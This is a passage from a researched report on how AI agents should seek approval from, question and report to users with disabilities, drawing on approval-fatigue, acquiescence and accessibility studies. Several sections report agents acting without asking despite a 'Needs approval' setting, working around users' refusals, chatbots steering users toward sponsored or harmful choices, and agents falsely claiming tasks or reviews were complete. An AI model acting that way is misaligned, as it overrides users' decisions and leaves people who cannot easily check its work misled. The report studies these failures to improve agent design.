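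Both of these formulas assume that a user who is asked gives a considered answer. People who have to approve many actions often stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, and this led to approval fatigue.

The largest body of data also comes from that product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But the company also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers did coding work and one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in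 a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file was not their own. Even so, a refusal rate of 17 percent near the start suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Many testers may not have understood the commands, or may have trusted the agent from the beginning.

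Asking saves less when the user isn't paying attention. If she catches a wrong action with probability q, asking saves (1 − p)qL. In the yoghurt example, asking saved the shopper with the mouse 3 seconds, assuming she caught every mistake. If she caught only 13.6 percent of them, it would save 0.4 seconds, and a 3-second question would not be worth asking. She would probably catch far more mistakes with yoghurt than testers did with computer commands, because she can tell at a glance whether she likes cherry.

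The kind of question seems to matter. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single action. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also concern what the user is trying to achieve, which she knows better than the agent does. Review is less useful when the prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

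Asking less often does not guarantee more careful answers. In the simulated day that Yan ran, one group approved or refused all 18 of the agent's actions, and approved 40 percent of those that nobody had requested. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had passed on to them, and approved 46 percent. People who had written their own rules approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, including a $25 airport lounge pass, though this figure is not strictly comparable because they saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". All three groups felt highly in control. The session took about eleven minutes, which is too short to show much about fatigue, but it did show that people can be asked for approval and feel in control without really making a decision.

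### The work of supervising

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The title of *Babysitting AI Agents* comes from a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. For that paper, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts, mostly in forums about programming and AI models, and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in ways the user had not expected.

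Complaints that an agent took a serious step without asking made up 4.2 percent of these, and complaints about needless questions 1.2 percent. Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often something happens, so Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. The users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a five-point scale. Across all 23 types of failure, they generally expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice, and they rated acting without permission as both serious and hard to notice.

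This is a reason to prefer asking when in doubt, but most of those 73 people worked in software or research and could presumably dismiss a prompt in a second or two. Approving all 18 actions in Yan's simulated day at 45 seconds each would take Ines thirteen and a half minutes, while the participants who approved every action needed less than two and a half. An agent that asks too often may be as useless to her as one that asks too rarely.

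### How current products decide when to ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five agents in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended either to ask constantly or to give users little control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, with no way to grant approval in advance. The researchers found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which ran a browser on a remote computer and opened Gmail without asking.

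Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Somebody who has chosen "Needs approval" reasonably expects the agent to ask, even though a draft is easy to delete and many users would be glad to skip the question. Michael and Roesner found no way to stop Claude from inferring permission except by blocking the tool. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made its automated reviewer an explicit option, which was off by default and applied to every tool in the session once turned on.

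These tests predate OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which screen actions automatically and pass only some of them to the user. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, announcing in October 2026 that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The reviewer allows safe actions, and when it blocks a risky one, Claude looks for another approach.

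Automated review can save a slow typist from answering dozens of prompts and, based on the evidence above, may catch more dangerous actions than she would. But in Claude Code, it checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would not stop to ask which flavour she wants, so it does not replace Morae's search for choices that the user still needs to make.

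An agent can also overreach by looking for a way around a refusal. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than expected. The paper notes that a workaround may be overreach if the user objected to the action's aim and not just its method. If Ines refuses to let her agent open her bank's website, she may not want it to look up her balance in an old email instead.

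Developers also reduce prompts without a reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84 percent fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. A sandbox can contain changes to files on a computer, but not the effects of a message sent to a landlord. Other products ask the user to approve a plan once rather than each step. This suits someone with slow input, provided the agent keeps to the plan. Departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5 percent of the failures in the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected.

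### Setting the level of confirmation

Users differ in how much they want an agent to ask, so they should be able to choose. A single control from "ask less" to "ask more" is quick to use, but the same person may want many questions about clothes and none about cleaning products. Detailed rules fit such preferences better, and Yan suggests the agent could propose them. After Ines has approved several messages to her attendant, the agent might offer to send such messages without asking, while still asking before it messages anyone new.

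She should have to accept the new rule explicitly, because repeated approval is weak evidence of what someone wants. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An agent that turned tired approvals into standing permission would repeat the mistake Oskar's agent made with his silence about the eggs.

For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This way, a fast user doesn't have to answer a prompt each time. Ines needs longer than most people to reach a button, so she has to be able to set the length of the countdown.

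### A combined rule

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement called an approval gate. It blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to the user, sorting them by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. That covers consequence and reversibility, but it leaves out how sure the agent is of what the user wants. A fuller rule would go through these steps in order:

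1. If the law reserves the decision to the user, ask.
2. If she has set a rule that covers the step, follow it.
3. If the step is on the developer's default list of serious actions, ask.
4. Otherwise, ask when (1 − p)L + v > c.

Her own rules come before the developer's list so that they can override it. In the last step, L depends on whether the mistake can be undone and whether she would notice it in time. Let h be the probability that she notices while she can still undo it, U the burden of undoing it, and M the burden of living with it. Then L = hU + (1 − h)M.

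Suppose Ines lets her agent book trains after nine without a routine confirmation, as long as it is sure which one she wants. It is 95 percent sure about the noon train. Changing the ticket would take her 600 seconds, and travelling on the wrong train would be as bad for her as losing 7,200 seconds. If she is certain to notice a mistake in time, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 600, or 30 seconds. Answering a question would take her 45 seconds, so the agent should book. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she would not notice, the average loss from a mistake, L, rises to 1,260 seconds and the expected loss from acting rises to 63, so the agent should ask. An agent that reports its bookings clearly can therefore ask less often.

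Nobody will know these numbers exactly, and an agent should not present them as if it did. Rough values are enough to separate the easy cases:

| Step | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text the attendant "running late" | Her own rule | Send |
| Give notice on her flat | The developer's list | Ask |
| Choose between two identical cartons of milk | L and v are both close to zero | Choose one |
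| Pick a photo for her sister's birthday card | v is high | Ask |

The agent can save her more time by asking its questions together, before the first step that she could not easily undo. If she does not answer, it should pause that step and carry on with anything that does not depend on it, since a switch user may still be navigating to the button. Waiting can sometimes mean losing an option, as when a train has one wheelchair space left. If she has allowed the agent to make free reservations, it can reserve the space and tell her how long she has to decide.

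## How can a question be put without steering the answer?

An agent can ask at the right moment and still get an answer that isn't the user's choice. If it asks Ines "Shall I book the noon train?", she may say yes because she wants that train, because she doesn't know there is another one, or because saying yes is the quickest way to end the conversation. Researchers who interview disabled people have studied this problem for more than forty years.

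### Saying yes whatever the question

Acquiescence is a tendency to say yes or agree regardless of the question. Carol Sigelman and colleagues (1981) looked for it in interviews with people with intellectual disabilities by asking pairs of questions with opposite meanings, such as whether someone was usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Many people said yes to both. Sigelman and colleagues advised interviewers to generally avoid yes-or-no questions. They also described recency, a tendency to pick the last option in a list.

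Acquiescence can badly distort a result. Suppose a service asks 100 people whether they want to move to a new day centre. Thirty of them say yes to anything. Of the other 70, 20 want to move and 50 want to stay. The service counts 50 in favour of moving. If it had asked the same people whether they wanted to stay, it would have counted 80 in favour of staying, because the 30 who say yes to anything would have said yes to that too.

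Later researchers doubted that this tendency is characteristic of people with intellectual disabilities. Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, objected that earlier studies had not published detailed transcripts, and showed that people in such interviews also disagree and resist. Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues (2022), in *The adaptation of self-report measures*, reported that studies testing whether acquiescence is more common in this group than among other people found mixed or contrary evidence. Acquiescence also occurs in surveys of the general public, and *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* attributes it partly to mental shortcuts. Some studies found more of it by telephone than face to face and others found no difference, which is relevant to agents that take instructions by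 voice call.

When a person's answers contradict each other, the interviewer is often the cause. In a pilot interview for *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, a man explained that support staff chose his clothes every morning. When asked if he was happy with that, he said he was quite happy, but when asked if he would rather pick his own, he said he would. He may have taken the first question to be about his general mood, or he may have been content with the arrangement and still have preferred a different one. An agent that stopped after the first question would have recorded his approval and missed his preference for choosing his own clothes.

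*Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) describes a case from Rapley's research in which a woman called Anne answered "no" to a survey question. The interviewer needed "never", "sometimes" or "usually", so he kept offering her those words until she changed her answer. An agent filling in a form with a fixed list of answers could easily do the same.

Most people who use intellectual disability services can answer questions about their own lives. In *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability*, interviewers judged that 62.1 percent of 11,391 adults understood the questions and answered consistently. For the rest, more than a third, a single yes would be weak evidence, though clearer questions might have helped some of them.

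### When "yes" comes out instead of "no"

A person with aphasia, a language impairment usually caused by a stroke, may know exactly what they want but say "yes" when they mean "no", repeat their previous answer, or misunderstand the question. Their nod may also contradict their words. Speech software would transcribe the "yes" correctly but detect none of these problems.

Clinicians therefore look for a signal that works, such as a tap or a thumbs up, and test it on questions with known answers. *Self-Perception of Physical Function Contributes to Participation in Cognitively- and Physically-Demanding Activities* screened people with aphasia by reading them a three-sentence story twice, then asking four yes-or-no questions about it. Anyone who got at least three right could join the study. Someone guessing would pass 31 percent of the time, so the researchers added a fuller assessment whenever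 they were in doubt. With ten questions and a pass mark of nine, a guesser would pass about 1 percent of the time, but a test that long would tire many people.

An agent could run a short check of this kind when the user sets it up, and repeat it on days when her answers seem inconsistent. It should tell her why it is asking, because a competent adult will reasonably feel insulted if she has to confirm that snow is cold before she can order groceries.

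### What human supporters do

A popular alternative to the yes-or-no question is the either-or question, which names both options so that a reflexive yes doesn't answer it. Supporters often put a picture next to each option. Kooijmans and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and rated their confidence in 74 recommendations for questioning people with intellectual disabilities. They had low confidence in the advice to replace yes-or-no questions with either-or ones, because newer studies conflict with it. They had high confidence that more people understand yes-or-no questions than any other kind, and that adding "I don't know" stops people from picking an answer at random. Pictures seem to help, but a picture the person doesn't recognize may add to their confusion. Most of the studies left out people with severe disabilities.

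Supporters can also ask again with the options reversed. Someone who always picks the last option will then contradict herself, but someone who guesses between two options will still give the same answer twice half the time. The risk is that people often take a repeated question to mean that their first answer was wrong. In one of the meetings Pilnick and colleagues recorded, a student called Sally chose painting from a set of picture cards. Her teacher, who had wanted an activity Sally had already done at college, asked almost the same question again, and Sally repeated her answer and pointed. Staff later cited Sally's lack of concentration as a reason to pursue options she had resisted. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research, describes a study in which about four in ten young people changed an answer when an interviewer repeated a leading or yes-or-no question, usually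 replacing a correct detail with a wrong one. A supporter can reduce this risk by explaining why she is asking again and putting the question in a different form.

Talking Mats is a set of picture symbols and a textured mat. *TalkingMats as a decision aid to promote involvement in choice and decision-making* describes three groups of symbols: the topics, the options within each topic, and a scale along the top of the mat. If the topic is meals, the supporter might hand the person a picture of eating with other people, which she places under "like", "unsure" or "dislike". She considers one option at a time, can answer without speaking, and can see all her answers together at the end and move any that look wrong.

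Small studies of Talking Mats were encouraging. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* describes one with 18 people with dementia, in which satisfaction with discussions improved, though the carers felt more involved than the people with dementia did. *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* (Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson, 2026) reports the first randomized trial, with 101 people receiving home care in Sweden. After meetings with care managers, people who had used the mats rated their involvement at 3.82 on a four-point scale and the others rated theirs at 3.62, but the difference was not statistically significant. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

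The trial could have missed a benefit from the mats, because scores were already near the top of the scale, the same staff held both kinds of conversation, and about a quarter of the participants did not complete the questions after the first meeting. It also measured whether people felt involved, and someone can feel involved in a meeting that ends with the wrong plan. Still, the trial removes the best reason for assuming that a picture-based screen will give people more say. Staff also found the mats slow and thought it unrealistic to use them for a whole needs assessment.

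Aura Kagan and her colleagues in Toronto developed Supported Conversation for people with aphasia. The supporter acknowledges that the person is competent, for instance by saying "I know that you know", and helps the person show it. The supporter writes down key words while saying them, draws, and offers written "yes", "no" and "?" for the person to point to. She then sums up what she thinks the person meant so that he can correct her. In a 2001 trial, Kagan and colleagues trained 20 volunteers in the method and compared them with 20 untrained volunteers. People with aphasia, who received no training themselves, got their messages across better when they talked with trained volunteers. The trial measured the quality of conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about decisions.

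Easy-read text uses short sentences and common words, often with pictures. Information Access Group's *How to make your survey inclusive* describes a comparison in which 49 of 56 people could answer a survey written for people with intellectual disabilities, while only 21 could answer an ordinary one. People need to be able to answer a question, but an easy-read question can still be leading.

Supporters may also ask the person to say the choice back in her own words. Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003) studied doctors treating people with diabetes who had trouble reading health information. The doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12 percent of the new ideas they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check tended to have better-controlled blood sugar, though those doctors may have been better in other ways too. Saying a choice back shows whether the person understood it, but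 not whether she was talked into it.

### How the agent influences the answer

An agent also chooses which options to list. The shopping agents mentioned earlier chose only from the cheapest 40 percent of products, and a shortlist built the same way would leave out most of the range. The user would then have only three cheap pairs of headphones to choose from. Even Morae's accessible menus contain only the options its model selected. An agent can reduce this problem by stating how it made the list ("the three cheapest of 41") and offering the rest.

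The order of the options can also steer the answer. Survey researchers have often found that people favour the first options in a list they read and the last ones in a list they hear. A screen reader user hears the list but can move back through it, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. Shuffling the options for each user would stop one seller from always benefiting, but it would not help someone who takes whatever comes first. It would also inconvenience people who remember where things are on the screen. An order the user picks, such as price or distance, is easier to follow and leaves the agent less room to steer.

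Defaults strongly influence people's answers. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent chose to donate. When the default was to donate, 82 percent kept it. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent agreed to donate. The third figure suggests that, under the first default, many people's answers did not reflect what they wanted. Defaults have even more influence when changing one takes a minute of scanning with a switch.

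Recent experiments show that AI recommendations can shift people's choices too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people pick an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time when the search engine promoted it, and 61.2 percent of the time when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Most people didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. Disclosing a commission may therefore do little to protect a user from its influence.

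The effect extends beyond minor decisions, such as choosing an e-book, to choices that harm people. In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people advice from either a neutral agent or one with hidden aims. In financial decisions, 62.3 percent of those with the manipulative agent moved towards a harmful option, compared with 35.8 percent of those with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent.

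An agent can also persuade without hiding anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. An agent that gives five facts supporting one option and one supporting another is therefore steering the user, even if all six facts are true.

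These three experiments sampled the general public. Some participants probably had disabilities, but the researchers did not set out to study disabled people. Someone who can't easily look at the alternatives might be more open to influence, and someone who has spent years dealing with pushy helpers might be less so, but both possibilities need testing.

### What silence counts as

Suppose an agent asks 100 people to approve a change and treats no reply within 30 seconds as a yes. Forty approve, 20 refuse, and 40 don't answer in time. The company behind the agent can report 80 percent approval although only 40 people agreed. Those who didn't answer in time may include people who never heard the prompt, were still moving a highlight towards "no", or had gone to answer the door.

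Under European data protection law, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent to the use of personal data. W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines generally require a site that sets a time limit to let users turn it off, lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or extend it after a warning that gives them at least 20 seconds to respond. Ines, who needs about 20 seconds to reach a button, would barely have enough time to respond to that warning.

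If the user doesn't answer, the agent should leave things as they are wherever possible. A countdown that ends in action is acceptable if the user has asked for it and can undo the result. If waiting carries a risk, as when a prescription is about to run out, the agent should say so in the question.

### A change of pharmacy

Oskar, the blind man whose agent bought the wrong eggs, gets his medicines from Hill Street Pharmacy. An online company, Quickmeds, offers to deliver them. His agent could ask:

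> Great news! Quickmeds can deliver your medicines free. Switch now and never queue again?

The buttons are "Yes, switch" and "Maybe later", and neither lets him refuse permanently. The screen reader's focus starts on "Yes, switch", so pressing Enter accepts. The prompt describes one option favourably, doesn't mention the other, and omits that he would lose the pharmacist who explains his tablets to him.

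A more neutral version would be:

> Where do you want to get your repeat medicines? Nothing changes until you choose.
>
> - Hill Street Pharmacy, where you go now. You collect them the same day and get advice in person.
> - Quickmeds, an online pharmacy. It delivers them in two days and gives advice by phone.
> - I don't know yet.

The focus starts on the question, and no option is selected in advance. Each option's label includes its facts, because a screen reader user who jumps from one control to the next may hear only the labels. The labels give the same kinds of facts about both pharmacies, in the same order. The question is still not perfectly neutral, since one pharmacy has to come first and the agent chose to mention advice. It mentioned advice because Oskar had told it that he relies on the pharmacist. He can ask for a recommendation, and the agent should tie it to something he has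 said.

Ruth, a hypothetical woman with an intellectual disability, uses the same pharmacy. Her version could be:

> You get your tablets from Hill Street.
>
> You can keep going to Hill Street.
>
> Or Quickmeds can bring your tablets to your door.
>
> Which do you want?

She can choose a photograph of the shop she knows, a photograph of someone delivering a parcel, "I don't know" or "Help me choose". If she picks "Help me choose", the agent could borrow from Talking Mats by asking separately how she feels about walking to the shop, seeing the pharmacist and waiting in for a delivery.

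Suppose Ruth picks the delivery. The agent shouldn't simply repeat the question, since she might think she got it wrong. It could say it wants to check it has understood, then ask what she will do when her tablets run out. If she says she will go and see the pharmacist, she may have misunderstood, or may not want to lose those visits. The agent should then leave her pharmacy arrangements unchanged and offer to go through the choice again with someone she trusts. It shouldn't treat the mismatch as proof that she can't decide. Developers would have to test both versions with the people who would use them, as Kooijmans and colleagues recommend for questionnaires.

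### Longer questions

Neutral questions take longer to hear. The leading prompt and its buttons come to 18 words and the neutral one to 47, so at 180 words a minute, Oskar listens for about 16 seconds instead of 6. A longer question can also bias the answer if it is harder to follow. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research showing that people are more likely to give biased answers as the mental demands of a question increase.

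Ten extra seconds is a short time to spend on a decision that could affect Oskar's medicines for years, but a long time to spend on yoghurt. If each question took the shopper with the mouse ten seconds longer, her agent should ask only when it is less than about 78 percent certain, instead of 95 percent. For small purchases, the agent should usually name two or three options in a few words, or follow a rule she has set.

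It also matters who suggested the idea. If Oskar says he wants to move to Quickmeds, "Move your prescription from Hill Street to Quickmeds?" is a fair question. He needs the longer version when the agent suggests the change. He should also be able to tell the agent to stop suggesting pharmacies, which would save him all 16 seconds.

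## What must an agent explain to a user who cannot easily check its work?

Suppose Oskar chooses Quickmeds, and his agent tells him that it has moved his prescriptions. A sighted customer could glance at the page to check that the change went through. Oskar would have to search the page with his screen reader, or wait to see whether the tablets arrive.

### Failures that sound like success

Kodandaram, Ashok and colleagues had eight blind screen reader users try an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The agent ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It fully completed 52.5 percent of the commands, partly completed 34.3 percent and failed at 13.2 percent. On the partly completed commands, it got through an average of 68.3 percent of the necessary steps before going wrong.

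An agent that does nothing is easy to catch, but some of its other failures are much harder to notice without sight:

- Lost constraints: asked for Arial at size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font and forgot the size. About a fifth of the partly completed commands went wrong in this way.
- Defaults in place of the request: asked for a 3D pie chart, it inserted the first pie chart on the menu.
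- A missed final step: asked to save a document as a PDF, it chose the PDF format but never pressed Save.
- A false report that an option does not exist: asked to set custom margins in Word, it reported that there was no such setting. Word has one, in a dialog the agent had not opened.

The false report about margins may do the most lasting harm, because a user who believes it will stop looking for the setting.

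The researchers counted these failures whether or not participants noticed them, so the figures don't measure how often the agent failed silently. They also cover only the tasks people chose to try. Some participants did not let the agent handle banking or passwords, and some stopped trying a kind of task after the agent had failed at it several times.

### The missing "Saved"

A sighted person can watch an agent move the pointer and take over when it goes wrong. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) examined how much agents differ from people who use assistive technology in the way they work. They recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on the same tasks.

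| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99.1% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 84.6% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with the screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The researchers meant the keyboard-only condition to resemble screen reader use, but the agent could still see the whole screen and could not use what the screen reader announced. The agent's score therefore shows how much it depended on the mouse, but gives little evidence of how it would perform without sight.

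An agent's poor keyboard skills may not matter if it simply does the job, but they do matter when the user has to follow what it did or finish the task herself. "I clicked the gear at the top right" doesn't help someone who navigates with the Tab key.

The blind participants listened for words such as "Saved" or "Added to cart" before considering a task finished. The agent often went through all the earlier steps but stopped before pressing the last button, as GPT-5 had done with the PDF.

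### Newer agents' reports

Newer agents complete more tasks, but their reports are not always more dependable. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, one of the weaker models in the diary study, completed 113, and the newer qwen3.7-plus completed 290. The older agent wrongly reported success on 118 of the 248 tasks it failed, and the newer one on 64 of the 71 it failed. Silent failures became less common overall, but they made up a larger share of the newer agent's failures.

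However, the older agent reported that it had failed 142 times, and the newer one never did. When the newer agent failed, it reported success nine times out of ten, compared with just under half the time for the older one. A user of the newer agent would encounter fewer errors but get no warning of them. This comparison does not establish a trend, because it covers only two models and they differ in more than age.

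Agents built on the largest companies' 2026 models also make false reports. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Claude Opus 4.7 declared about 65 percent of the altered tasks complete, but it had failed 55 percent of those. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a fake success message that the researchers had planted, and stopped without checking the order's status.

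*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

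These were programming agents, and the companies have since released newer models. But a blind tenant who asks an agent to read all her landlord's letters and work out what she owes is giving it the same kind of task. If it skips a letter, the total will still sound complete. Users describe similar experiences on Reddit, where the agent had misreported what it did in 10.3 percent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found.

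### Accessibility as a separate goal

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat accessibility as an alignment problem, one about what the agent aims for and how it behaves. They drew 778 examples of tasks, such as reading labels, crossing streets and using websites, from 417 publications about help for blind and visually impaired people.

Hu and colleagues argue that developers usually build agents for people who can check the output at a glance, correct mistakes easily and see what the agent sees. A blind user often can't do any of these. Mistakes also do more harm when they concern a road crossing or a dose of medicine. An agent that aims for the highest average success may therefore be a poor assistant. They call their alternative "accessibility alignment", in which the agent's goals and behaviour fit the abilities of the people who rely on it and the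 risks they face. An agent that reads medicine labels, for example, would be judged mainly on whether it reads doses and warnings correctly, and on whether it declines to answer when the photo is too blurred.

A made-up comparison shows why the goal could change which agent is better. Agent A completes 95 of 100 tasks and reports all 100 as done. Agent B completes 90 and reports eight of its ten failures. A sighted user notices every failure immediately and fixes each in five minutes, so she loses 25 minutes with A and 50 with B. Oskar also needs five minutes to fix a failure the agent reports immediately, but an hour to fix one he discovers days later. He loses 300 minutes with A and 160 with B. A developer who ranked the agents by completed tasks would choose A for both users.

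Hu and colleagues answer the objection that general-purpose agents will solve the problem as they improve. They reply that an agent can do well across many tasks and still be unsafe for a particular group, and that a more confident and independent agent can be worse for people who cannot detect its errors. The *CURA* results give this reply some support. But the objection also has merit. If agent A completed 98 tasks in 100, Oskar would lose only 120 minutes with it and should prefer it to B, even though A never admits a mistake. The 778 examples show what people need help with, but not how often agents fail or whether better models will be enough.

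The other objection is that this is a matter for interface designers. Hu and colleagues reply that many failures begin before anything reaches the interface, for instance when an agent acts on a guess instead of pausing. Their reply is convincing, because even perfectly labelled buttons in the agent's window would not have revealed Word's custom margins to a user whose agent had just said they didn't exist.

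### Before an action

Participants in the diary study sometimes wanted the agent to describe the controls and options on an unfamiliar screen rather than take over, so that they could decide whether to act themselves, ask for guidance or hand over the task. Before important or hard-to-undo steps, they wanted it to explain its plan, state its assumptions and wait for approval. One participant said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own."

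Before it acts, the agent should therefore tell the user what the options are, how they differ and what each would change, including effects outside the task. If moving to Quickmeds cancels a repeat order at Hill Street, Oskar needs to know that while he can still decide against moving.

Some participants also wanted to learn to do the task themselves. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant built for this. It gives keyboard instructions based on what is on the screen and what the screen reader has just announced. Twelve screen reader users completed more unfamiliar tasks with it than with their usual tools, such as search engines and AI assistants, and found the work less demanding. Someone who has learned where a setting is can also check whether an agent changed it.

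### During an action

The agent in the diary study spoke after each action, and Morae also gives audio feedback. Spoken updates let a blind user know that the agent is still working and give her a chance to stop it. Unlike the checks discussed earlier, these updates do not require an answer.

Too much explanation can burden the user. If a form takes forty actions and the agent takes three seconds to announce each one, she has to listen to two minutes of speech and may miss the one announcement that matters. The agent could instead announce each stage ("Address done, now on payment") and anything unexpected, and give more detail when she asks.

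### After an action

When it finishes, the agent should report what it changed, what it left at its default and what it is unsure about. Defaults are easy to leave out because the agent took no action on them.

The agent also needs to separate what it did from what happened as a result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still requested 100 results at a time, which the agent could have discovered by running the search. Similarly, an agent that saves a file should check that the file exists, and one that returns a coat should check the order's status on the shop's page.

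Expressing doubt is harder. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who used apps that describe their surroundings or read text. Some thought confidence ratings would save time by letting them discard poor results quickly, while others expected the extra information to interrupt them. A rating for a whole answer also does not show which part is doubtful. If the agent says "I couldn't read the expiry date", the user knows what to check, and the sentence takes about as long to hear as "I am 85 percent confident".

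The agent should begin with the result and any problem, and leave the rest until the user asks, because long answers take time to hear. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, an app that describes photos. In everyday use, the median length of the participants' side of an exchange was 10 words, and the app's was 160. Hearing 160 words takes 53 seconds at 180 words a minute, though many screen reader users set a faster speed. Some blind users interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) got long answers even after asking for short steps.

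### One explanation for two readers

Suppose an agent has filled in a form to renew a bus pass and is about to send it. For a sighted user, it might write "Nearly done! Please check the fields in yellow." Oskar's version could be:

> I've filled in your bus pass renewal but haven't sent it. I changed your address to 12 Mill Lane. I left the council's reply method at the form's default, which is a printed letter, but it can also reply by email. I'm not certain about the last digit of your old pass number. I read it as 3, but it could be 8.

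The first line gives the state of the task, and nothing depends on colour or position. Each item holds one fact, so Oskar can skim the list line by line or check his address character by character. Participants in the AskEase design study suggested this layout for instructions. A brief "all done" would leave out defaults like the printed letter, which Oskar won't be able to read.

Ruth, who has an intellectual disability and can see, might get this version:

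> I have filled in the form for your new bus pass.
>
> I have not sent it yet.
>
> I need to check one number on your old pass.
>
> Please get your old pass.

Each sentence written for Ruth has one idea, and the agent asks her for one thing at a time. It can ask about the letter next, because she may want an easy-read version. A photograph of the pass with the number circled would also help her, but it would be useless to Oskar. Someone who is blind and also needs plain language would need Ruth's sentences without the photograph.

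The shorter version also gives the agent more influence, because the agent decides which facts are unimportant enough to leave out. Ruth should be able to ask for the rest, or go through it with someone she trusts.

### How blind people check what AI tells them

Blind people already have many ways to check an app's output. In interviews with Alharbi and colleagues, they described trying apps on familiar objects where a mistake would do no harm, using their other senses, comparing one app with another, and choosing when to involve a sighted person.

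Users can catch an agent's errors most easily when they already know the subject. One person interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement this way, although the system had not indicated any uncertainty. In the study of Be My AI, a woman heard that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it could not be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong answers about things that were difficult to check, such as microwave controls and washing machine knobs.

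Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, watched 12 blind people use AI tools on spreadsheets. All of them checked the output, by inspecting cells with their screen readers, questioning the same AI again, asking a different one or relying on what they knew about the data. Of the 18 errors observed, 15 were in visual work such as charts and coloured cells, and about half of those 15 went unnoticed. The participants were already sceptical and worked hard at checking, so telling them to be careful would not have helped them catch the errors they missed.

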